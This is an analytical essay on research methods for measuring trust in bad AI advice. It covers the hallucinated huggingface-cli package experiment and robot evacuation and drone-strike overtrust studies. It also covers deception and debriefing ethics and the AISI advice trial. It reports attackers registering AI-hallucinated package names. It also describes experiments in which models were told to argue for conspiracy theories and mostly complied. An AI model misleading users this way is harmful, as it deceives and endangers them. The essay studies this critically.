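Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, tested whether anyone would install such a package. He had noticed that several models kept recommending one called huggingface-cli. A tool of that name exists, but programmers have to install it under a different name. Lanyado published an empty package under the name huggingface-cli. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024.

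Whichever figure is right, the experiment shows that an attacker could have got code onto a lot of machines, but not how many people followed a chatbot's advice.

Some downloads come from automatic scanners that inspect new packages. Lanyado tried to allow for these by publishing a second package with a nonsense name, which nobody would install on purpose, and counting its downloads. This is a good control for programs that download everything, but it doesn't account for computers that reinstall a project's whole list of packages each time they rebuild it. If 333 such computers each downloaded the package once a day, they would produce about 30,000 downloads in three months. A single programmer could be responsible for several of these computers.

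The people who typed the command may not have got it from a chatbot. The security company Aikido notes that Alibaba had copied the false command into its own instructions, so anyone who followed those was trusting Alibaba. Others could have guessed the command, since it is natural to try installing a tool called huggingface-cli under that name. That may be why the models made the same mistake. The nonsense package can't correct for such guesses, because nobody would guess its name.

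The download count also has no denominator. If 30,000 people installed the package after a chatbot recommended it, the rate would be 60% if 50,000 people had seen the recommendation and 3% if a million had. Only the companies that run the chatbots could find out how many saw it.

Researchers could measure what share of programmers install a recommended package by moving the decoy into a sandbox. They could ask programmers to build something on a practice machine connected to a private copy of the package library, and have the chatbot recommend a different invented name to each participant. Because nobody could guess the name or find it elsewhere, every installation would trace back to one recommendation. The researchers could also see who looked the package up before installing it. But they would lose the main advantage of Lanyado's test, which was that programmers were doing their own work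 and had no idea anyone was counting.

That advantage comes with an ethical problem, since the people who downloaded the package never agreed to take part. An empty package does no damage, and while the researcher has the name registered, an attacker can't use it. But a programmer who installs it learns nothing from the mistake unless the researcher adds a notice, and may type in the next invented name just as readily.

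## Staged and virtual emergencies

Someone in a smoky corridor has seconds to choose a direction and is probably frightened, whereas a programmer who doubts a package can look it up before installing it. Wagner (2021) argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in emergencies tend to be tense, confused and inattentive, and may react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. A calm person's questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do in a fire, so researchers try to create fear and time pressure without putting people in real danger.

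Researchers can stage a false alarm, but a convincing one is dangerous because someone who thinks the building is burning may panic, run and fall on the stairs. If the alarm is unconvincing, they can't tell what the results mean. Wagner adds that word of a fake emergency spreads quickly among students, so researchers have to finish such a study within a few days and nights.

Panic may be less common than this suggests. Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, note that people tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. But one person who panics during a staged alarm can cause an injury.

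Most of these studies use robots, not chatbots, to guide people out of buildings. Robots suit this research because people must immediately follow or ignore a robot's directions, and researchers can see which they do.

### A staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that had just made mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some sessions it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

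Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit. The robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. That group is small enough that, even if one in five people who had seen the robot fail would ignore it, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 followed it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' expectation that people would not follow a robot that had proved unreliable.

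The robot's advice to leave by the back may have been sensible, because the smoke was in the corridor the volunteers had used to enter. No group faced the same smoke without a robot, so we don't know how many people would have left by the back anyway. Georgia Tech mentions research showing that people sometimes leave by a familiar entrance and ignore nearby emergency exits, but smoke in the familiar route could change that.

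The smaller follow-up trials came closer to testing dangerous advice. Georgia Tech reports 42 volunteers in total, which leaves 16 for these trials. For several of them, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Some people followed even that direction, and most did not take the safe way out through the entrance. Those who did not take it may include people who stood and waited, so they did not necessarily all obey the robot.

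According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that the high rate of following may have occurred because volunteers knew they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. None of these reasons would apply in a real fire.

### The same decision on a screen

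People behaved differently in a computer game. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find their way out of a virtual building twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. In one version, 129 participants read that there was an emergency and that they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Among those who used the robot in the first round, 29 of 30 chose it again if it had led them straight to the exit, but only 31 of 60 did if it had taken a roundabout route or stopped somewhere with no exit.

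In the other version, 106 people could lose a $1 bonus by being slow. After a bad first round, 42 of 60 chose the robot again, although only 24 said they had trusted it. A trust questionnaire would therefore have predicted behaviour much better in the imaginary emergency than in the task with money. The robots and time limits also differed between the two versions, so the emergency story may not explain all of the difference.

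The two results may differ partly because of when the robot made its mistake, and not only because the staged fire had smoke and an alarm. The on-screen robot had failed during the evacuation itself, whereas the robot in the staged fire had failed earlier, on a calm walk to a meeting room. People in the staged fire also began to question the robot when it made mistakes during the emergency.

Wagner describes a later on-screen experiment in which the robot made its mistakes before the emergency, as in the staged fire. In some versions it then led people all the way to an exit, and in others it pointed them towards the next robot. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. These are the shares who followed:

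| What participants had seen | Robot led the way | Robot pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake, crowd | under 12% | 3% |

Even when the robot had made no mistake and there was no crowd, far fewer people followed it on screen than in the corridor with real smoke. A researcher who had run only the on-screen test would have badly underestimated how many people would follow the robot in the staged fire. Wagner says that physical experiments meant to check his laboratory's simulations have had mixed results, and argues that evacuation research also needs real-world tests.

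### Building an emergency in virtual reality

Virtual reality is a compromise between showing an emergency on a screen and staging one physically. Participants wear a headset, so the emergency surrounds them, but there are no real stairs to fall down. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) explain how they run such a study.

A physical robot greets the participant and explains that the study is about using robots as guides to new campus buildings. During the consent process, the participant learns that a program will choose what happens, with possibilities ranging from ordinary teaching to life-threatening emergencies. The participant sits in a swivel chair, puts on the headset and sees a virtual copy of the laboratory, with the robot in the same place. They walk by sliding their feet. They take a lift to the first virtual building from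 a part of the laboratory they have never seen.

Nothing bad happens in this step. The robot gives a short tour, then reminds participants that they can go anywhere, with or without it. They explore for two minutes, learn that they can leave by any exit, and choose one themselves. This is meant to prevent people from following the robot later only because they think the simulation requires it.

In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation mistakes, then leads the participant to a room where they rate the building and the robot. A few seconds after the participant finishes, they hear gunshots and screams, a bystander dies in front of them and a window shatters. The robot tells them to hide when they could escape, and later tries to lead them towards the attacker, past exits that other people have used. In a comparison group, the robot announces the emergency and shuts down.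 Researchers measure how far each participant follows the robot's bad recommendations.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a fire scenario in which smoke fills the building and bystanders collapse while a robot leads the participant away from marked exits. Participants return to the virtual laboratory before taking off the headset, and the researchers debrief them.

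The virtual-reality equipment also records where people look, how tightly they grip the controllers and how wide their pupils are. This could show whether someone who walked past an exit had noticed the sign, which would be hard to tell in a staged fire.

### Following a robot towards the fire

Researchers at the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, have since completed a much larger study with about 300 students, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Hong (2026) reports the main results in a Korean news article headlined *Three in five ignored the exit and headed into the flames on a robot's word*. The researchers copied their laboratory down to a red stapler on the desk. In the simulated fire, a device around the neck gave off a smoky smell and a heater blew warm air. In the simulated shooting, participants heard recorded screams and breaking glass.

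The robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, it told participants to follow it, and 59% went past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The rate was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a plain one. When the robot shut down instead, everyone immediately fled or hid.

The comparison with the robot that shut down fixes the main weakness of the 2016 experiment. Nobody headed for the danger without the robot's guidance, so the robot seems to account for the entire 59%. The advice was also plainly dangerous, unlike a detour to a back door. But a robot that shuts down also makes it obvious that people must look after themselves. The figures also don't show how many people would have followed a human guide who had got lost twice, so the 59% may reflect trust in guides generally as much as trust in robots.

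The gap between the two robots is large enough to matter to a designer. If each group had about 100 students, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 7 to 33 percentage points. Students who liked the robot were also more likely to follow it into danger. Hong reports the researchers' explanation that stress narrows attention and makes people want to rely on others, which puts them at risk when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

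Other research suggests that mistakes can hurt a robot's reputation more if it looks human. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, report that people become more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. Both findings can be true, since a person may grow wary of a robot in conversation and still follow it in a fire. Anyone choosing a robot for emergencies would need to test whether people follow it as well as how they feel about it.

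### Simulated drone strikes

Unlike evacuation studies, where the participant is the one in danger, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied decisions that would endanger other people. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without ever learning whether they had been right.

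The robot disagreed at random half the time, whatever the correct answer was. In the first experiment, with 135 students, people changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. They changed only 1% to 2% of their answers when the robot agreed, so second thoughts explain very little of the switching.

Accuracy in the first experiment was 72.1% before the advice and 53.8% after the robot disagreed. If people were initially just as accurate in the cases where it disagreed, they would have changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The dermatologists who classified skin lesions changed only 14% of their right answers after wrong advice. They were experts looking at the image, while the drone participants were relying on a glimpse they could barely remember.

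It is fair to call this overtrust in the sense that the advice made people perform worse. Calling them foolish would be harsher, because switching was often a reasonable choice given what they knew. The robot had told them it could process such images, though it also said it could make mistakes, and nothing afterwards revealed that it was guessing. People in the second experiment rated its ability at the task well above their own.

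Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the task feel serious by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing would not protect the innocent. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that the idea of killing troubled them.

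But the researchers acknowledge that the task wasn't very stressful and bore no resemblance to how armies identify targets. The study is better evidence of how uncertain people respond to a partner that seems confident than of how soldiers or frightened people would respond. Its percentages also shouldn't be applied to a drone operator who can zoom in, ask a colleague or wait.

### From the headset to a real fire

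*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a direct check on whether virtual reality predicts physical behaviour in evacuations. The researchers fixed their plan in advance by preregistering the study, then recreated an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality. In both versions, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of nearer ones they knew.

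The two versions matched closely in which exit people chose, how long they took to leave and how much they trusted the robot. This is better support than most safe tests have, because the choices themselves were similar, not just the relative sizes of effects. The researchers also used the virtual data to predict people's paths in the physical building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. The error is probably this small because they predicted each person's next position from the last few, which is much easier than predicting whether someone will follow the robot.

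However, the physical emergency was staged too. Suppose 60% of people follow the robot in the headset and 60% follow it during a staged alarm. The rate in a real fire could be 20% or 90%, and these two results would still agree. They could agree partly because participants in both settings believed the alarm was part of the study.

The validation also covered a fairly mild case, in which following the robot meant a longer walk to an unfamiliar door, with no gunfire or flames in the way. It is good evidence that virtual reality can replace a staged alarm of that kind, but weaker evidence that 59% of students would walk towards a real gunman.

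Nobody can compare these rates with behavior in real fires until buildings have emergency robots, but researchers could check how people behave without a robot. Real evacuations often begin slowly. Wagner notes that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. The Merced students whose robot shut down all sought safety immediately, perhaps because the danger was in front of them. The virtual emergency may therefore better represent how people act when they see flames than how they act when they first hear an alarm and wonder whether it is real.

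Bad advice could do a lot of harm in that earlier period, since a person who already suspects a false alarm needs little persuading to stay. UC Merced's *How I AI* mentions a study from the same laboratory in which more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

### Whether feeling safe changes the answer

Participants in all these studies have good reason to believe that no experimenter would let them be hurt. Someone in a headset almost certainly believes this. Many participants in staged alarms may believe it too, since those in the simulated evacuation mentioned earlier found the evacuation hardly credible.

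This belief probably makes some people more willing to follow bad directions. In the on-screen emergency by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 31 people used the robot again after it had failed them, and they mentioned curiosity 13 times when giving their reasons. Few people in a real fire would follow a lost robot out of curiosity. The free exploration in the Merced method shows participants that they can leave the robot, but it doesn't stop them from wondering where it is going.

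Everyone sought safety when the robot shut down, which Hong takes as a sign that participants weren't treating the emergency as a joke. Their behavior suggests that they understood the scene and played it seriously, but it doesn't show that they were afraid, because people also run from fire in video games.

Feeling safe could also make people follow advice less often. If fear narrows attention and makes people seek someone to rely on, calm participants will notice exits that frightened ones would miss. The low rates on screen and the high rate in the smoky corridor fit this explanation, but they also fit others. So the 59% could be too high or too low, and there is no obvious way to correct it.

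To find out how much believing in the danger affects behavior, researchers could ask participants how real it seemed before telling them the study's purpose. They could then check whether those who felt most at risk were more or less likely to follow the AI's advice. Pupil size and grip strength would give a second measure of how threatened participants felt, one that doesn't depend on what they are willing to admit.

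An experiment would better test whether people follow the robot because they feel safe. Holbrook and colleagues were adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to turn virtual injuries into real pain. Researchers could have a random half of participants wear it, warn them that a wrong turn would hurt a little, and compare how many in each half followed the robot. A drop from 59% to, say, 30% would suggest that feeling safe explains much of the original figure. If the rate hardly changed, that explanation would look weaker, although a brief sting is much milder than a burn.

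The suit would also be more demanding for participants, and an ethics committee might no longer consider the risk minimal. Even without pain, some people find these simulations unsettling. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), where participants played the attacker, about a quarter of the 102 who answered a survey rated the experience as more than slightly dangerous.

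## Deceiving participants and debriefing them

Participants know that a virtual fire can't burn them and that the patient in a vignette is imaginary. To make them believe that the danger is real or that the advice is sound, researchers usually have to deceive them and explain afterwards. This explanation, the *debriefing*, has to reveal what was false about the study and correct any bad advice, and correcting the advice is often harder.

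### What participants take home

A researcher might invite people to a study of how they use chatbots without mentioning that it is about bad advice. This withholds the hypothesis without saying anything false, whereas a cover story misinforms participants about the study's purpose. Milgram's volunteers thought they had joined a study of memory, and the people who set up Lit and colleagues' practice computer thought they were testing how useful a chatbot was. When researchers present false advice as sound, they also give participants a false belief about the world outside the study, such as how much of a medicine is safe to take.

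A participant who goes home believing that a toxic dose is safe may take it months later or recommend it to a relative, whereas never learning what a study was really about seldom harms anyone.

A study can mislead people about both the adviser and the advice. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues asked 81 people to diagnose eight imaginary patients each. After each diagnosis, participants heard a recommendation that seemed to come from an AI. The researchers had written all the recommendations, and a program picked one that agreed with the participant in half the cases and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. Participants switched diagnosis in 148 of the 324 cases where the recommendation disagreed with them. When it agreed, their confidence rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, so some of them probably became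 surer of a wrong diagnosis.

The debriefing explained that the recommendations were preset and were not medical advice. That corrected what participants believed about the adviser, but those who had just heard a plausible reason why certain symptoms point to a certain disease could still believe it afterwards.

### What the rules say about deception

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

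Debriefing participants by the end of data collection, the latest the code allows, is reasonable for a cover story but much too late for false medical advice. If a study collects data for six months, its first participants might wait that long to be corrected. The code does tell psychologists who delay a debriefing to take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm, and when the false belief is about a dose, it is hard to think of a reasonable measure other than correcting it the same day.

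Psychologists must also take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they are aware of. Under the 1982 version, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, they had to try to remove any misconceptions that had arisen. The newer wording is easier to satisfy, because a researcher who never asks what participants now believe will be aware of few misconceptions. The wording may change again, as the association was still revising its code in August 2026. The task force was due to discuss the current draft at a convention that month, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

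In the United States, an IRB can approve a consent form that omits some information. The conditions resemble the Belmont Report's, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the whole study, not just the omitted part, to involve no more than minimal risk. The omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the form must still tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. That would surely include the chance that the study's chatbot recommends an unsafe dose.

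The exemption for brief, harmless studies covers deception about the "nature or purposes" of the research only if participants agree beforehand to being unaware or misled, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* applies the same condition to surveys and interviews, and to studies that only withhold information.

The regulation mentions false information only about the research itself, so a researcher could argue that a wrong answer about a film doesn't deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the study. That reading seems too lenient to me if participants think they are using an ordinary chatbot, because a chatbot instructed to mislead them is a large part of the study's nature.

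Advance agreement doesn't make every deception acceptable. Guidance from HHS (2017) gives two examples. In the first, which qualifies for the exemption, diners agree to fill in a survey, knowing that researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end, and a random half see suggested tips. In the second, students agree to a study that hides some of its goals and methods, then use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team rejects them. This study doesn't qualify, because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated, including when they learn the truth. Participants could feel similarly humiliated if they learned that they would have taken a toxic dose because a chatbot told them to.

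### Baumrind's objections to Milgram

Psychologists have argued about deception since Milgram published *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). The psychologist Diana Baumrind attacked his methods in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964), arguing that volunteers have a right to expect the experimenter to show some concern for their welfare. She thought the most harmful procedures in the long run were probably those that made people lose their dignity, self-esteem or trust in rational authority. She also doubted that a laboratory was a good place to study obedience, since volunteers arrive expecting to do as the experimenter says.

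Milgram replied that he had not set out to cause stress and that his results had upset people more than his methods had. He suggested that nobody would have objected if every participant had stopped at the learner's first sign of discomfort (quoted in Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*). When he surveyed the participants a year later, 84% were glad to have taken part and 1.3% were sorry, according to the Open University.

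Few researchers collect evidence like this, and it counts against the idea that most of Milgram's participants suffered lasting harm. But it only partly answers Baumrind's criticism. A person can be glad afterwards about something they never agreed to, and people who believed they had given a stranger dangerous shocks had a strong motive to think the experiment had been worthwhile. 1.3% of the 740 participants in the versions that Haslam and colleagues combined would be about ten people.

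Researchers who study dangerous advice today also can't argue as easily as Milgram did that their results surprised them. Earlier experiments have shown that many people follow bad advice, so researchers have to plan for participants who will.

*Baumrind's Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2013) reports that fifty years later Baumrind still objected to deceiving people when asking for their consent, and still thought that some participants had probably suffered lasting harm. According to a Macmillan textbook, however, the vast majority of social psychologists accept deception when it is the only way to study something important.

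Baumrind worried that deceiving participants could reduce their trust in authority. If an advice study leaves people trusting chatbots less, that may do them good. It would be worse if they trusted researchers or doctors less, which could happen if the study's chatbot posed as a doctor.

### Whether deception makes people suspicious

Economists' main objection to deception is practical. They pay participants according to the choices they make, so the results mean little unless participants believe the stated rules. If volunteers learn from psychology studies that experimenters lie, they will stop believing economists too, which is why teams such as Maier and colleagues promise participants that a study contains no deception.

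The evidence on whether deceiving participants affects later studies is mixed. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter had students play a game about trust and falsely told some of them that their partner was human. The researchers then revealed the lie and invited everyone to another study a few weeks later. The deception affected who came back and some of the choices they made. In *Much Ado About Deception* (2012), Barrera and Simpson ran two experiments and concluded that neither being deceived nor hearing about deception made later results less valid.

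Whether participants suspect a trick in the current study probably matters more for research on advice. In a 2008 review of the arguments about deception, Hertwig and Ortmann found that suspicious participants in conformity experiments tended to conform less. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants suspect the chatbot is a trap and all ignore its advice, while 30% of the other 80 follow it. The study will find a rate of 24%, although the rate among participants who took the advice at face value was 30%.

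Researchers could drop the suspicious participants, but they may be cautious people who would also have ignored the advice at home, in which case 30% is too high. Suspicion can also raise the rate, since someone who guesses that a practice computer is fake has no reason to protect it.

### Honest alternatives

The most direct alternative is to ask people in advance for permission to mislead them, which researchers call *authorised deception*. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to consider it where appropriate. There is some evidence that asking permission need not spoil a result. In a study of placebo pain relief, Martin and Katz (2010) told some volunteers beforehand that the description of the study would be misleading in some respects. The placebo relieved their pain about as well as it did for volunteers who weren't told.

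That is encouraging, but following advice is a choice and pain relief is not. Participants who know that a chatbot study contains a lie can look for it, and they could easily suspect a recommendation to take five times the usual dose. Their suspicion would lower the measured rate of following dangerous advice. Some people will also refuse to take part, and if they are the ones who generally distrust advice, their absence would raise the rate. The a measured rate could therefore be too high or too low. Researchers could find out which by running a harmless quiz with planted errors, asking only a random half of the participants for permission to mislead them, and comparing how often each half accepts the errors.

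Truthfully warning participants that some information may be wrong imposes less on them than deceiving them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave this warning in the conspiracy experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and participants also knew that they were talking to an AI. Despite the warning, the AI raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. Every participant got the warning, so we don't know how much higher the figure would have been without it.

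A general warning may make a study more realistic, because public chatbots carry similar notices. A precise warning probably changes behaviour more than a general one. The dermatologists who knew their AI's accuracy seldom abandoned a correct answer when the AI gave wrong advice, though their expertise may explain this better than the warning does.

Researchers can also use mistakes that a model really made, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with questions about films. Such mistakes resemble the ones users encounter. Some models now refuse to mislead people, and using real mistakes avoids this problem. When Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for conspiracy theories, three tried to in 88% to 97% of conversations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. In most of its other conversations, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory.

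Using real AI mistakes instead of invented ones doesn't entirely remove the deception. If dangerous answers are rare, almost no participants will see one by asking their own questions. If researchers instead collect dangerous answers and show one to every participant, they have to either say that they selected the answers or let participants assume the answers are typical. A real mistake about a dose is also as dangerous to believe as an invented one, so it needs the same correction.

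### Whether debriefing works

The best-known evidence that debriefing can fail is *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them invented scores, telling some that they had done very well and others that they had done very badly. The experimenters then explained that they had assigned the scores at random beforehand. Even so, participants who had been told they did well continued to rate their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly.

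One explanation is that people had thought of reasons for their score, such as being good at reading others, and still believed those reasons after learning that the score was false. A false recommendation usually comes with reasons too. Someone who reads that a high dose works better because the body absorbs only a little of it may later accept that the dose was wrong but still believe the claim about absorption.

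Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing that described how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, and it generally got rid of people's false impressions of themselves.

Newer results are more encouraging. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. Belief in the stories and false memories of the events had declined, and the stories' small effects on people's health plans were gone. But the follow-up covers only people who responded to it, and they may have read the debriefing more carefully than those who didn't.

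Costello and colleagues tested a much more thorough correction. Participants had chosen a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI had argued that it was true. They then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. After that they talked to a second AI, which had the whole first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. These are the average changes in belief, in points out of 100:

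| Experiment | After the AI argued for the theory | After the correction | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first column for people's initial beliefs.) On average, participants ended up believing the theory less than before they joined. The correction also worked in the last experiment, which used newer models, some of which had raised belief by over 20 points.

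This is strong evidence that a tailored correction changes what people say they believe, at least for a few minutes. People rated their belief straight after the second conversation, when it was obvious which answer the researchers thought was right. The effect may well last longer. In an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, people whom an AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory still believed it less two months later, but no AI had first argued for the theory.

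The average belief in a false claim can also fall below its starting point while some people still believe the claim more than they did at first. If 90 of 100 people end up thoroughly sceptical and 10 remain convinced, the correction looks like a success. It more or less is one if the claim is about the moon landing, but if the claim is about a toxic dose, the researchers would have to find the 10 people who still believe it.

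The misleading conversations also raised people's trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale and increased their belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. The researchers measured both before the correction, so it is unclear whether either went back down. If participants stop believing one piece of dangerous advice but still trust chatbots more than before, they may be easier to mislead next time.

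Rebutting each false claim can also miss some of the deception. In the third experiment, the AI had to argue for the conspiracy theory using only accurate information. Only about 6% of its checkable claims were clearly false, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A chatbot could give misleading advice in the same way, such as by listing real studies in which a supplement helped and omitting those in which it damaged the liver. The debriefing would then have to supply the omitted information.

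### People who leave before the debriefing

A debriefing at the end of a study helps only the people who reach it. Five people, about 6% of the total, started Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' online study but didn't finish it. Some of them may have heard false recommendations without learning that the researchers had written them. In the conspiracy experiments, about as many people dropped out after hearing arguments for a theory as after hearing arguments against it. That protects the comparison between the groups, but it doesn't help people who left partway through the false arguments and missed the debriefing.

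Suppose 2,000 people in an online study read false advice about a medicine, and 5% leave before the debriefing. If half of those 100 believe the advice and 4% of the believers later act on it, the study has put two people in danger. An ethics committee that reviewed only the debriefing text would miss this risk.

Participants can also finish a study without being told the truth about it. Gina Perry, who has studied Milgram's archive, found that many of his participants went home thinking the shocks were real and learned otherwise only from a letter months later, although the Open University says he revealed the experiment's purpose immediately. The users in the Reddit experiment didn't know they were in a study, so they had no reason to expect a debriefing.

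Researchers could get people to finish the study by withholding payment from those who leave early, but US rules let participants stop at any time without losing benefits they are entitled to. It is better to correct each piece of advice as soon as the participant has responded to it. This makes people warier of the next piece, so it works best when each person sees only one. Researchers can also put the false advice last, show the correction to anyone who presses a button to leave, and send it through the recruitment website to anyone who leaves without pressing it. If believing the advice for even a day would be dangerous, the study should use different advice.

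### What a good debriefing contains

The most important part of the debriefing is a specific correction, such as "The chatbot told you that five grams a day is safe. That is false, and we wrote it. More than three grams can poison you." A vague statement like "Some of the information may have been inaccurate" leaves people to guess which part was wrong. The debriefing should then address the reasons the chatbot gave, add any facts it left out, and name a source that people can check, such as the leaflet in the packet. Participants who got good advice should read the debriefing too, because they may have heard about the bad advice from someone else.

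The debriefing should also explain why the researchers lied and why an honest study would not have worked. Telling people that false beliefs often outlast a correction seems to help, as it did for Ross and colleagues, and gives them a reason to read the correction twice. People who followed the advice may feel stupid, so it is kind to tell them that many others did the same, which is usually true.

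Researchers then need to check that the correction worked, for example by asking participants what dose is safe. Anyone who answers incorrectly should receive another explanation, preferably from a person. BYU makes the lead researcher responsible for watching for distress and responding to it. This is difficult online unless researchers ask participants how they feel during the debriefing and someone reads the answers.

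After telling participants the truth, researchers can ask again for consent to use their data, as Lit and colleagues did. This matters because some people would not have joined if they had known, but withdrawals can bias the result. Suppose 40 of 100 people followed the advice. If 10 of them withdraw their data out of embarrassment, along with 2 of the other 60, the measured rate falls from 40% to 34%. Researchers should report how many people withdrew, so that readers can work out how much the rate might have changed.

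Participants should leave with a copy of the correction and the name of someone to contact. Researchers could also send a short message a week later to ask what participants now believe about the dose and whether they have taken any. This would help identify some of the people for whom the effect of the debriefing didn't last.

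## Following real users after real advice

Researchers can also make the follow-up message the main measurement. They let people ask a chatbot about their own problems, wait a few weeks and then ask them what they did. Participants make real decisions, so researchers don't have to guess whether people would act the same way at home as in a quiz or a virtual fire. But because the decisions are real, researchers have to remove harmful replies before anyone sees them, so they can't test dangerous advice directly.

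### The AI Security Institute's trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a study of this kind in July 2025, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through a website for paid research. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered some questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

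The researchers randomly assigned one in nine people to a control group that talked about hobbies or interests. Everyone else discussed a problem from their chosen topic with one of eight versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete advice and included the participant's personal details. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

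Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had.

That figure is the share of people who followed at least one suggestion, and a chatbot can make many suggestions in 20 minutes. Someone who gets six suggestions and has a 20% chance of acting on each has a 74% chance of acting on at least one. A large share of people can therefore follow something even if they are unlikely to follow any particular recommendation, and the chance of following a particular recommendation is what matters for dangerous advice.

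The denominator of the 75.6% figure is also unclear. When the researchers sorted conversations by topic, 73.0% of people who discussed health had followed the advice, as had 70.5% of those who discussed relationships and 64.8% of those who discussed careers. All three rates are below 75.6%, and too few people discussed other topics to raise the overall rate that high. The researchers apparently used different denominators for the overall rate and the topic rates, perhaps because they excluded people who said they had received no advice from only one of the calculations.

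### What the hobby group reveals about self-report

In the control group, 59.5% of people also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot gave this group advice about hobbies, at about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the figure is not a baseline in the usual sense. People reported following advice about personal problems 16 percentage points more often than advice about hobbies (75.6% versus 59.5%, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22 for the difference).

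It doesn't show how many people did something because the chatbot recommended it. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group that discussed the same kinds of problems without getting advice. They would later ask the people in that group whether they had done the things the chatbot recommended to others.

The hobby group's answers also raise doubts about the 75.6%. The hobby group's 59.5% could be accurate, since advice about hobbies is often easy and pleasant to follow, but it could also reflect how readily people say yes when a researcher asks whether they took advice. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or wanted to give a good impression.

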